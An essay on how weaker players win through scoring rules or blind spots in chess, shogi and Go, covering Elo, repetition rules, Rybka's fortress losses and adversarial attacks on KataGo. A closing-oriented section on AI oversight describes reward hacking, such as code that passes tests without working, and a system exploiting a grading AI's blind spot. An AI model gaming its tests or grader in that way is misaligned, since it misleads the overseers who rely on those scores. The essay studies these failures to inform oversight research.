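# Winning by the Rules Instead of by Strength: Scoring Loopholes in Games and Their Lessons for AI Oversight

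## What it means to win without playing better

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a Go program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo was playing at settings where it is better than any human. Yet one of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the new program.

The new program had not won by being good at Go, so its win needs another explanation. Weaker players beat stronger ones in many games. Sometimes they win because of how a rule is worded, whether the rule covers how the game ends, how someone judges the final position, or how an organiser adds up the scores. In other cases the rules play no part, and the stronger side has a blind spot that nobody had looked for. Telling these cases apart requires a definition of strength and a way to divide up a rulebook.

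### Four parts of a rulebook

A rulebook lists the legal moves. In Go, a player may put a stone on an empty point (with a few exceptions) or pass. The rulebook also defines when the game ends, which in Go is after both players pass in succession, and how to score the final position. Two people usually agree on which regions each would have kept had they played on, but a computer needs a written formula to determine this. Other rules combine results across many games, as in a tournament table or a rating list.

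A single action can fall under more than one of these parts. A pass in Go is a legal move, and two consecutive passes end the game.

### Strength and the Elo formula

Strength here means how well a player scores on average against many opponents. The usual measure is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised for American chess. Only differences between ratings carry information. If D is the gap between two players, the stronger one's expected score per game is

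E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a win worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. The 10 and the 400 are conventions from chess. For a gap of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so E = 1/1.316, or 0.76. For 400 points E = 1/1.1, or 0.91, and for 800 points E = 1/1.01, or 0.99. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten.

FIDE (2023), the International Chess Federation, rates its players from a printed table, to which the formula is a close approximation.

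| Elo gap | Stronger side, formula | Weaker side, formula | Stronger side, FIDE table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.760 | 0.240 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.92 |
| 800 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 1.00 |

An expected score counts each draw as half a win, so it is not the same as a chance of winning. The weaker player's expected score of 0.091 at a 400-point rating gap could mean about nine wins in a hundred games, or about eighteen draws and no wins. A rule that turns lost positions into draws can therefore raise a weak player's score substantially without that player winning a game.

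Rating rules can also have loopholes, meaning results or actions that the wording of a rule allows and its makers did not intend. After each chess game, FIDE changes a player's rating by K × (score − expected score), where K is 10 for players who have reached 2400. Until October 2025, it treated any rating gap above 400 points as exactly 400 for all players, so a win over a far weaker opponent always gained such a player 10 × (1 − 0.92), or 0.8 points. According to ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025), Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, entered weaker tournaments, won all 11 games against opponents rated 2250 or lower, and gained nine points. He won those games as the better player, but the old rule let them raise his rating in a way FIDE had not intended. FIDE now uses the true gap for players rated 2650 and above, who gain nothing from beating someone more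 than 735 points below them.

### Strength against exploitability

A player can have a high average result and still lose every game to the right opponent. Exploitability is how badly a player does against the opponent best suited to beat it. In game-theoretic terms, Wang and colleagues define it as how much better the best possible reply to a player's strategy does than the value of the game, which is the result when both sides play perfectly.

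Rock-paper-scissors shows how far the two measures can differ. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, perfect play on both sides is worth 0. A player who always throws rock finishes first among players who favor scissors but loses every game to an opponent who always throws paper, so their exploitability is 1, the highest possible. A player who throws at random has an exploitability of 0 and finishes around the middle of any group.

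Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for Go, which has roughly 10^172 possible positions. Researchers can instead train an opponent against one fixed program and measure how often it wins. The win rate gives a lower bound on the program's exploitability, since a better-suited opponent may exist. An excellent record against the program's usual opponents doesn't give an upper bound.

The program that beat KataGo plays at very different strengths depending on its opponent. It also won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo, another program stronger than any human, without having trained against it. In the comments on a forum post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers calculated that a player who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would have a rating of about 3,245 and rank among the best 250 in the world. But over more than 2,300 games on a public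 Go server, the program ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's grade. The game records in *Human games* show that the novice on the team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

KataGo beats professionals, the new program beats KataGo, and a novice beats the new program, even though professionals beat novices. These results are not transitive, meaning that A beating B and B beating C does not guarantee that A beats C. No list of ratings can represent this loop, because each player would need a higher rating than the player it beats, and therefore a higher rating than itself. The Elo formula makes the stronger assumption that rating gaps add up: if A is 200 points above B, and B is 200 above C, then A's expected score against C must be 0.91.

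Even dice can form a loop, without blind spots or psychology. Die A has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. The higher roll wins. A beats B in five of the nine equally likely pairings, B beats C in five of nine, and C beats A in five of nine. Elo ratings fitted to these results would rate all three dice equally and wrongly predict an even contest for every pair.

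*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies in which each beats the next. The proof treats early moves as signals. If each player can send n bits through its moves while either can still win, two strategies can announce which of 2^n strategies they are, then play out the game so that the winner matches a prearranged table. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle. Half a Go board has room for at least 1,000 bits.

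Strategies that throw games by arrangement are weak, and the paper's wider hypothesis is that loops are common at middling skill and become rarer towards the top, so that a diagram of the game looks like a spinning top. Data from nine games fitted that shape, and *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it again by counting three-way loops in real-world chess. If the hypothesis holds, a program as strong as KataGo should have been well above the level where loops are common. But a novice-level opponent could beat it almost every time, which is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, at least for programs that learn by playing themselves.

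### Four ways for the weaker side to come out ahead

We can sort these cases into four kinds by keeping the moves the same, changing the rule, and seeing whether the winner changes.

- (a) A clause decides the result directly. The same moves under a different clause give the win to the other side.
- (b) A clause leads the stronger side into a real mistake. Changing the clause afterwards does not undo the damage, though the mistake would not have happened without it.
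- (c) The stronger side blunders and no clause matters.
- (d) Every single game has the right winner, and the way of combining the results picks the wrong one overall.

KataGo provides an example of each of the first three. For (a), an earlier program from the same team won by getting KataGo to pass too soon. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) explains that a computer scoring formula gave that program the win, although human players would have awarded the same position to KataGo. Passing was a blunder, since KataGo's training had mostly used that formula, but the win still counts as an example because the test is only whether a different clause would reverse the result, and here it would.

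When the researchers barred KataGo from passing in most positions, they created a weakness of type (b). In one game that KataGo would otherwise have won by 8.5 points, it had to move in a corner where whoever moves first loses stones, and it lost by 25.5. The 97% record against KataGo belongs under (c), although it is the upset that looks most like trickery beating skill. KataGo let its opponent capture a huge group of stones, and it would have lost under any reasonable scoring rules.

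Case (d) can arise even where there are no loops. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of three-player contests in which player 1 beats both rivals and Elo still ranks player 2 first. Suppose player 1 scores 55% against each of the others, while player 2 scores 95% against player 3. Over one game against each rival, player 1 expects 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 points and player 2 expects 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40. Elo ratings fitted to these results put player 2 about 77 points ahead and predict that player 2 will score 61% against player 1, although player 1 actually scores 55% in their games. In general, if player 1 scores g against both rivals and player 2 scores d against player 3, Elo wrongly ranks player 2 first whenever d is larger than 3g − 1.

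Whether the scoring has gone wrong depends on what the contest is for. Player 2 deserves first place if the aim is to collect points from the whole field, but not if the aim is to find the player who beats everybody. A case therefore belongs under (d) only once someone has said what the total was supposed to measure.

The dice are a starker example. A is the favourite against B on a single roll, but if each side rolls twice and adds the numbers, B wins 44 of the 81 possible combinations. *Intransitive Machines* (2018) describes sets of four dice in which rolling twice reverses the whole loop of which die beats which.

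Entrants can also distort a total by changing who else takes part. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) shows that near-copies of a player can distort Elo ratings. With the dice, suppose ten copies of B enter alongside one A and one C, and everyone plays everyone else once. Over 11 games, A's expected score is 6 points, each B's is 5.5 and C's is 5, even though C still beats A more often than not.

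These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A better clause fixes (a) and usually (b), better arithmetic fixes (d), and only a sounder player fixes (c).

### Why this matters for AI

An overseer is the person or AI model that judges or approves another system's work, and it may well be weaker than that system. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let it do the job anyway. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a standard definition from 2022, under which the supervised systems may be better than people at most of the skills a job requires. An overseer who cannot follow the work move by move has to rely on rules about what the system may do, when the work stops, how to judge the result and how to combine many judgements into one decision. The choice of rules can matter a great deal. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek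 and colleagues, 2025) models oversight as a game in which the overseer and the system it oversees have separate Elo ratings. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, the paper's estimates of the overseer's success range from 9.4% to 51.7%, depending on the game. In practice, the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Developers do increasingly use AI to oversee AI, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), so people must also check the overseer.

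AI systems under oversight also find gaps in how they are scored. In specification gaming, an AI system meets the literal terms of its task while defeating the purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking when it happens during training or because of it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) explains that it arises because developers train on stand-ins for what they want, such as user ratings in place of helpful conversation, or passed tests in place of working code. A program that passes its tests without working is an example of (a), since a better-written test would have failed it. But the weak point can also be the judge. Many proposals for keeping AI systems on course rely on a helper AI that grades the main one. Gleave and colleagues point out that if the helper has a blind spot like KataGo's, the main system can earn a higher grade by exploiting it than by doing the task.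 Wording the task more precisely would not remove that blind spot.

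## Repetition rules and move limits in chess, shogi and xiangqi

In chess, shogi (Japanese chess), xiangqi (Chinese chess) and Go, the players can reach a position where neither can safely do anything new. They move pieces back and forth, or capture and recapture in a loop, and without another rule the game would never end. A repetition rule determines what happens when the same position keeps recurring. Chess also has a move limit, which ends the game after a set number of moves without progress. Both kinds of rule assign a result to the deadlock, and that result often determines which player wants it.

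### The rules in chess

Under FIDE's Article 9, the player to move may claim a draw when the same position appears for the third time, even if other positions came in between. Two positions count as the same only if the same player is to move, the same kinds of pieces stand on the same squares, and the same moves are available. A player may also claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. Captures and pawn moves count as progress because later moves cannot reverse them.

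A player can claim a draw before playing the move that would complete the repetition or the fifty moves, by writing the move down and telling the arbiter (the referee). A wrong claim gives the opponent two extra minutes. If nobody claims, the game is drawn automatically once the same position has appeared five times or each side has made seventy-five moves without progress, although a checkmate on the last of those moves still wins. In *Fifty Shades of a Draw*, Gyomber, an international arbiter, writes that many inexperienced arbiters do not know how to handle these rules.

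Chess has no separate rule for perpetual check, in which one player attacks the enemy king on every move without giving checkmate. The checks lead to a repeated position, and the player giving them can claim the draw.

The two automatic rules date from 2014. Before then, two players who never claimed a draw could play forever. Labelle calculates the present maximum in *The longest possible chess game*. The sixteen pawns can make six moves each, for a total of 96, and 30 pieces and pawns can be captured. Eight of the pawn moves must also be captures so that the pawns can get past each other, which leaves 118 moves that restart the count. Players can delay each of these for 75 moves, but they lose half a move each of the three times the restarting moves pass from one side to the other. The longest game therefore lasts 118 × 75 − 1.5 = 8,848.5 moves.

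The fifty-move rule stops a player with no winning chances from playing on to exhaust the opponent. It also turns some wins into draws. In the twentieth century, analysts discovered endings that a perfect player wins, but only after more than fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. FIDE made exceptions for some of them and later withdrew the exceptions, so a defender who holds out long enough in these endings now gets half a point from a lost position.

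In December 2024, the German grandmaster Alexander Donchenko drew with Hikaru Nakamura at the World Rapid Championship in New York when he was about to be checkmated. On move 128, Nakamura gave a check that left Donchenko one legal reply, blocking with his last rook, which Nakamura could then capture with mate. Donchenko instead stopped the clock and called the arbiter, the Indian news site Onmanorama reported. The last capture had come on move 78, fifty moves earlier, and the arbiter declared a draw after checking the record.

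Nakamura had outplayed Donchenko and would have won if the limit had been fifty-one moves. The fifty-move rule decided the result directly, but only because Donchenko had kept count. A player has to claim the draw at fifty moves, and it becomes automatic only at seventy-five. If Donchenko had played his one legal move instead of claiming, he would have been checkmated long before then.

### Repetition in shogi, xiangqi and Go

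In shogi, repetition is called sennichite, "moves for a thousand days". It occurs when the same position arises four times with the same player to move and the same captured pieces in each player's hand (shogi players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own). Professionals then play a new game with the sides reversed. But if one player gave check on every move of the loop, that player loses for perpetual check. In one composed shogi problem, this exception conflicts with another rule, so it is unclear who has won.

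The replay gives White, who moves second in shogi, a reason to seek repetition. Moving first is a slight advantage, and a White player who repeats the position gets to move first in the replay. Yoshiharu Habu, playing White in a 2012 title-match game against Akira Watanabe, had a more urgent reason because he faced a forced mate. He gave up a piece to block the square that Watanabe's knight needed, then placed a gold general beside Watanabe's king, threatening mate himself. Watanabe had only one way to defend. The exchange of pieces that followed allowed Habu to repeat the threat, and the cycle continued until the fourth repetition. Habu moved first in the replay. Repeatedly threatening mate is legal in shogi, but giving check on every move would have lost him the game.

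Until May 1983, the shogi repetition rule counted repeated sequences of moves instead of repeated positions, so players could evade it. Suppose two different loops of moves, X and Y, both lead back to the same position. In 1929, Max Euwe, a mathematician who later became world chess champion, showed for a similar rule in chess that players can alternate such loops forever without playing any sequence three times in a row. The order begins X Y Y X Y X X Y. Counting positions prevents this, because the starting position appears for the fourth time after three loops, whatever their order.

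Xiangqi repetition rules are meant to penalize the player responsible for the deadlock. A player who gives perpetual check must stop or lose. The same applies to perpetual chase, which means attacking the same unprotected piece move after move, although the king and pawns may chase indefinitely. If one player is perpetually checking and the other is perpetually chasing, the one giving check must play a different move. If neither player is breaking a rule, or both are giving perpetual check, the game is a draw. The details differ between federations, largely because officials have to define what counts as a chase and as a protected piece.

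Positions can also repeat in Go. In a ko, one stone can capture another and the opponent could recapture at once, restoring the earlier position. The basic ko rule bans the immediate recapture, so the opponent has to play somewhere else first, preferably making a threat that needs an answer. Longer loops can still arise, for instance when three kos are open at once. Under Japanese rules, such a game has no result and the players start again. Other rulebooks have a superko rule, which bans any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. The player whose capture would complete the loop has to do something else, and may lose a large group of stones.

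### Who has to deviate

These rules would give different results for the same position. Suppose a player is far behind and sure to lose if the checks stop, but can keep checking forever as the opponent's king moves between its only two squares.

| Rule | Who must deviate | Result for the player giving check |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Nobody | Draw |
| Shogi | The player giving check | Loss |
| Xiangqi | The player giving check | Loss |
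| Superko, if applied to chess | Whoever would first repeat a position | Win or loss |

Under superko, the result can depend on which square the queen came from. If it starts on one of the two squares it checks from, the king's second move would restore the starting position, so that move is illegal and the player giving check wins. If the queen arrives from elsewhere, the first move that would repeat a position is one of the queen's own checks, so the attack has to stop.

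More generally, let *a* be the score a player expects from breaking the deadlock, and *b* the score that player expects if the opponent breaks it. In the example, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. A rule that makes the player deviate gives them *a*, and a rule that makes the opponent deviate gives them *b*. If repetition is a draw, both players will go on repeating as long as *a* is below ½ and *b* is above it. The choice of rule is worth a full point here, although neither player has found a better move. (Organisers can shift the balance further with draw odds, which count a draw as a win for one side.)

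This holds only if the players judge *a* and *b* correctly. A player who overestimates *a* will break a deadlock that should have been a draw.

### Rybka against Zappa, Mexico City, 2007

The chess programs Rybka and Zappa played a ten-game match for $10,000 in September 2007. Rybka was the favourite. It had won the computer world championship three months earlier, one point ahead of Zappa (Newborn, 2011, *2007*). During the match, PauloSoare called it the best program on all the ranking lists (forum thread, *Game 4 Rybka vs Zappa*). The real gap may have been small, since both programs were running on 8-core computers, and Zappa's team believed that theirs was slightly stronger on such machines.

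Rybka had White in game 4. By move 60, according to the moves in Chessprogramming Wiki's *Zappa versus Rybka 2007*, it had a queen and five pawns against two rooks, a bishop and one pawn. Each side had 14 points of material by the usual values (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop and 1 for a pawn), but Rybka's own evaluation put it ahead. Zappa had a fortress, which is usually a position where the side with less material cannot be broken down. Here, Zappa was instead the side that Rybka rated as worse. For nearly fifty moves, Rybka moved its queen and king around the board and found no way in.

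Around move 100, Rybka's operator offered a draw. The journalist Peter Doggers, who was standing next to the board, writes in *What a way to win* that Zappa had no winning chances, but its operator, Erdogan Günes, refused. Doggers asked him why. Günes knew that the fifty-move limit was close, that Rybka's program took the limit into account, and that its evaluation had Rybka ahead. Zappa therefore only had to wait for Rybka to give up a pawn to keep the game going.

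Rybka had made the last pawn move on move 60. On move 109, with 97 of the 100 half-moves (single moves by either player) needed for a draw gone, Rybka pushed a pawn to h6, where a rook captured it, and the count went back to zero. On move 120 Rybka pushed another pawn, to f6. Over the next two moves it lost that pawn and one more, and took Zappa's only pawn. Rybka then had a queen and two pawns against Zappa's two rooks and bishop, which were now free to attack. Zappa checkmated Rybka on move 180.

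The fifty-move rule explains why Rybka gave up the first pawn, but not its second pawn push, on move 120. Only 20 half-moves had passed since the last capture, so Rybka had another 80 before a draw under the rule. The second push matters for explaining the loss, and it looks like an ordinary misjudgement of a position that the first push had opened up.

Zappa won the match 5½ to 4½. A draw in game 4 would have made it 5–5. Even if Günes had accepted the offer, the arbiter, David Levy, would have had to approve the draw. One of his tasks was to check that both engines evaluated the position as a draw, and according to Doggers, Rybka did not.

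### How an engine chooses to lose a drawn game

An engine scores each possible continuation, usually in pawns, and plays the move with the highest score. A draw scores 0. Rybka's decision in game 4 would have gone roughly as follows, using invented numbers.

Early in the deadlock, the engine rates shuffling its pieces at +1.4, because its evaluation treats the advantage as lasting and its search is too short to show that nothing will come of it. Giving up a pawn rates only +0.6, so the engine shuffles. Once the fifty-move limit comes within range of the search, shuffling all the way rates 0, because it leads to a draw. Giving up the pawn still rates +0.6, so it is now the best plan available. The engine can put the sacrifice off until the last few half-moves, because waiting does not make it any worse. That would account for Rybka's timing.

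Sacrificing the pawn is the right choice if +0.6 is accurate, but if the resulting position is actually lost, the engine has given up half a point. In that case, it compared the two numbers correctly, but one of them was wrong. The error didn't affect its choice of move until the fifty-move limit removed the alternative.

Many engines have also had a "contempt" setting, which makes a draw worth less than 0. This is reasonable against weaker opponents. An engine rated 400 points above its opponent has an expected score of 0.91 per game, so a draw is 0.41 points worse than expected. If contempt is *c*, the engine will give up the pawn whenever it rates the resulting position above −*c*. The table shows what it does at the last moment before a fifty-move draw, with contempt set to zero and to half a pawn.

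| Engine's rating of the position after giving up the pawn | Draw worth 0 | Draw worth −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | Gives up the pawn | Gives up the pawn |
| −0.3 | Takes the draw | Gives up the pawn |
| −0.8 | Takes the draw | Takes the draw |

In the middle row, the engine with contempt gives up a pawn to reach a position it rates as worse for itself. It might still win from there against a much weaker player, but if the opponent has a solid fortress, the sacrifice is more likely to help the opponent.

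Contempt can make an engine more reckless once it faces a fortress, but earlier in the game it can help the engine avoid one. Kaufman (2008), in *The Milov vs. Rybka Handicap Match*, describes a match in which a later version, Rybka 3, gave the grandmaster Vadim Milov various handicaps and lost by 4½ to 3½. Kaufman, a member of the Rybka team, found that a high contempt setting helped the engine avoid blocked positions, and regretted not setting it higher in the handicap games.

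### Nakamura against Rybka, 2008

Human players learned to set this trap on purpose. *More on computers and humans* (Mackenzie, 2008) relays a reader's account of Nakamura's games against a computer on the Internet Chess Club. Nakamura would give up material to lock the position, then draw by the fifty-move rule. The computer was rated 3600 and he was rated about 3300. At that gap, the Elo formula predicts an average score of 0.15 per game for the weaker player, so each draw, which scored 0.5, gave him more than three times his expected result.

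*Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* (Copeland) describes a 2008 game that Nakamura won against the engine Rybka. He invited Rybka to push its pawns forward until they blocked the whole board, then twice let it take a rook for a less valuable piece. Rybka's evaluation now showed it winning easily, though rooks are of little use without open lines. With a fifty-move draw approaching, Rybka made the only pawn move that could avoid it, which opened the position in Nakamura's favour. He broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops instead of the usual queens, and gave checkmate on move 271.

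The clock also helped him. Each player had three minutes for the whole game, with no time added per move. Over 271 moves, that averages about two-thirds of a second each. An engine with less time searches less deeply, and Copeland writes that after its mistaken pawn move, Rybka missed a chance to set up its own fortress because it was so short of time. A few more seconds might have saved the game. In Mexico City, each engine had an hour plus 20 seconds per move, so time pressure is a much weaker explanation for that loss.

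Two other games show that a fifty-move limit and a locked position are not enough to beat an engine. Mackenzie played one of them in 2004, against Fritz 7 at reduced strength. He had blundered away a lot of material, but the board was completely blocked by move 45. Fritz made the same kind of decision as Rybka, pushing a pawn on move 94, just before the limit, and another on move 142. Neither push damaged its position, and it conceded a draw on move 192.

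In the other game, in 2014, Nakamura played Stockfish, then the world's top engine, with advice from an old copy of Rybka. In *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"*, Klein thought Nakamura might be trying to provoke the same mistake. Waiting for that mistake works only if the fortress holds and the player trusts it to hold. But on move 115 Nakamura opened the position himself, because Rybka's analysis suggested that Stockfish was preparing to break through. He resigned on move 147.

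In both of Rybka's losses, the move limit prompted it to give up a pawn, but it lost because it misjudged the position. Without a limit, it would have had no reason to give up the pawn when it did and could have gone on shuffling its pieces. If it had evaluated the position accurately, it would have taken the draw. A longer limit would only have postponed the decision.

### Fortresses and current engines

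Engines are far stronger now than in 2008, but they still misjudge some fortresses. A recent essay, *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, describes a position in which White has extra pieces but no way through, and Black can draw by moving the king around and capturing nothing. A beginner can tell that it is a draw. Stockfish, whose rating of about 3700 is over 800 points above the human record, evaluates the position as clearly winning for White until the fifty-move draw comes within range of its search. Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network, does no better.

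The essay's evidence is a constructed puzzle position, recalled from memory. It proves that the blind spot exists, but not that a current engine would lose a game because of it. To lose, the engine would also have to choose a pawn move or sacrifice that was actually bad, against an opponent able to punish it.

A commenter on the essay explains why developers haven't made this a priority. Several methods for detecting fortresses exist, and there has been some recent progress. But every change to Stockfish has to be tested in many games between versions of the program, and fortresses are so rare in those games that detecting them hasn't added enough strength to justify the extra code. The commenter thinks developers could fairly easily make a version without this weakness if people accepted slightly worse results overall. Because the tests measure strength and not exploitability, an engine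 can keep passing them with a weakness that would be exposed only by an opponent who deliberately builds fortresses.

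## Scoring the final position: how weak Go programs beat KataGo

KataGo, like Stockfish, had weaknesses that its usual opponents did not expose. Professionals and enthusiasts had used it since 2019, and as far as anyone knows, none had exploited a serious weakness. Then Wang and colleagues trained programs solely to beat it. The first weakness they found involved how computers score a finished game of Go.

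### How people and computers score a game

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to control more of the board than the opponent. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it, and takes its stones off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

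When both players have passed, there are usually still some dead stones on the board, which their owner could not save if play went on. Capturing them would be a formality, so people leave them there and agree at the end which ones to remove. If they disagree, they play on until it is clear which stones are dead, or a referee decides.

The Tromp-Taylor rules, the standard for computer Go, treat every stone left on the board as alive. A player's score is the number of their stones plus the number of empty points in areas that touch only their colour. Empty areas that touch both colours count for neither player.

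The two methods can produce different winners. In this position on a 5×5 board, X is a black stone, O is a white stone and a dot is an empty point.

```
5   .  O  O  X  .
4   .  O  O  X  .
3   .  O  O  X  .
2   .  O  O  X  .
1   X  O  O  X  .
    a  b  c  d  e
```

The black stone at a1 is dead. White can capture it by playing a2, and if Black moves first, White can still capture it and make two eyes. Human players would remove it and give White all of column a. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the stone stays and scores a point for Black. The four empty points above it then count for neither player, because together they touch both colours. The table leaves out the bonus points that White usually gets for moving second.

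| Method | White | Black | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The players agree that a1 is dead | 15 | 10 | White |
| Tromp-Taylor, if both players pass now | 10 | 11 | Black |
| Tromp-Taylor, if White captures a1 first | 15 | 10 | White |

The formula gives the same result as the players if White makes one more move before passing, so the only danger is passing too early.

KataGo's version of the formula removes dead stones only when they are inside the territory of a group that would survive even if its owner passed for the rest of the game. White's group here would not survive, because if White kept passing, Black could play a2, a3, a4 and a5 and capture all ten white stones. The stone at a1 therefore stays on the board, and Black still wins.

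### Training a program against a frozen KataGo

KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. A search then tries the suggested moves and the likely replies. Visits measure the amount of search, and are roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. With no search, KataGo plays like a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that with more than about 128 visits, it is better than any human.

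KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. The researchers trained their attacking program similarly, but against a frozen copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. The attacker learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers let it query that network on any position, which anyone who downloads KataGo can do, but gave it no access to the network's internal values.

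The attacker began by playing at random, so it would have lost almost every game to KataGo and had little to learn from. The researchers therefore started it against earlier, weaker versions of KataGo and moved it to a stronger version whenever it was winning often enough. For a later attacker, they then gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

KataGo took at least 15,881 GPU-days to train, where a GPU-day is one V100 chip running for a day. The first successful attacker took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% as much. The later, more powerful one took 2,223, or 14%.

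### The pass attack

Playing on a full-sized board, the first attacker settled in one corner, let KataGo take the rest, and scattered a few weak stones there. KataGo then passed, and the attacker ended the game by passing too. *Pass attack*, a page of the researchers' game records, explains that KataGo could easily have captured most of those stones. Because it had not, the empty points around them counted for neither player, while the attacker scored its whole corner, as in the 5×5 example.

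Against KataGo without search, the attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games. The researchers examined a sample of 250 games, and KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them. After its last move in each game, KataGo's network put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points, but one move later it lost by about 86.

Even very crude programs could sometimes beat KataGo this way. One played random legal moves around the edge of the board and passed whenever passing would win. As White, it won 45% of its games against KataGo running without search. An earlier version of KataGo, also without search, lost every game to a program that played at random over the whole board. But the trained attacker lost overwhelmingly to a novice on the research team.

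A small amount of search stopped the attack. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the attacker won 15% of games, or 88% if it also simulated KataGo's search. At 16 visits, the attacker won only 8% even with the simulation, and from 32 visits the attack no longer worked. With very few visits, KataGo may pass without examining what happens if the opponent passes next. Once the search includes that reply, which ends the game, the formula scores the result as a loss for KataGo, so it plays on.

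### The dispute over the pass attack

Many Go players did not accept that KataGo had lost. They thought the researchers had beaten a scoring formula, not a Go program. Some suspected that KataGo had passed as a courtesy, since it has an optional setting that makes it pass early when a game is nearly decided. One commenter thought KataGo deserved praise for playing the way its human users want, even though this made it lose under the formula.

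Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched that setting off. KataGo can play under many rulesets, and its network receives the current one as an input, so it had the information it needed. Wang and colleagues also chose the ruleset that should have suited KataGo best, because no other was more common in its training games, although KataGo's developer, David Wu, put that ruleset's share at between a few percent and 20%.

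The effect of search supports the researchers. If KataGo had been playing to win under human rules, searching further ahead would have confirmed that passing was fine. Instead, 32 visits of search were enough to make it stop passing. KataGo was therefore making a mistake under the rules it was playing by, because its network had not learned to recognise these positions without search. The critics still have a point that the mistake matters little, since it doesn't reveal any flaw in how KataGo judges which stones are alive, and people rarely run KataGo with so little search.

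Because a scoring clause directly decided these games, the researchers could stop the attack by barring KataGo from passing while it had any legal move outside completely secure territory. The attacker then lost all 1,600 test games. The restricted KataGo won 461 of 1,000 games against the normal version at 2,048 visits, so the rule weakened it only slightly. But the rule also made KataGo play on long after a game was decided, which annoys human opponents, and it created the corner weakness described earlier.

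### The cyclic attack

The researchers then trained a new attacker against the restricted KataGo. This attacker could not win by ending the game early, but after long training it began to win by capturing stones.

The attacker first places a small group where KataGo will surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the empty points next to it. KataGo has many chances to rescue the ring but usually plays elsewhere. For most of the game, its network typically estimates a 99% chance that KataGo will win, and that estimate often drops only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

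The stones are gone before anybody counts, so a different scoring rule would not have helped KataGo. Search did not cure the weakness either. This is how often the attacker beat the normal version of KataGo, with no restriction on passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

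By the Elo formula, a score of 97.3% would put the attacker about 620 points above KataGo, yet it plays like a novice against ordinary opponents. The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 83%, but even 58% is far too high for a novice. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

More search does help in individual positions. The researchers took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and went back to its last chance to win each one. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. But those losses were to an attacker that had trained only against modest amounts of search. The fully trained attacker set its traps further ahead. In its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the decisive mistake came an average of about 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4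 in the games with less search. The researchers also gave KataGo 1 billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at 1 million, and it chose a losing move every time.

### Other programs and human attackers

A weakness in one program might be an accident of its code. To check, the researchers played the attacker, without retraining the attacker, against Leela Zero, another Go program stronger than any human. The attacker still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves, so many of its predictions were wrong. It still won 8 of 132 games, a slightly better rate than against ELF OpenGo.

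People were much better at adapting the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program then available on the Go server KGS. Pelrine then gave it three, five and nine extra stones at the start, and won each time. With a nine-stone start, a human professional would win virtually every game against any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move.

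Other players have since used the attack against several top programs, including FineArt, from the Chinese company Tencent. The attack is a general plan that a person can understand and adjust, rather than a memorised sequence of moves. The attacking program needed a million games to find it, but people could then learn it from the game records.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

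Wu began training KataGo against the cyclic attack in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of the games it played against itself started from positions where such an attack was already under way. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used just 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved networks, it won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

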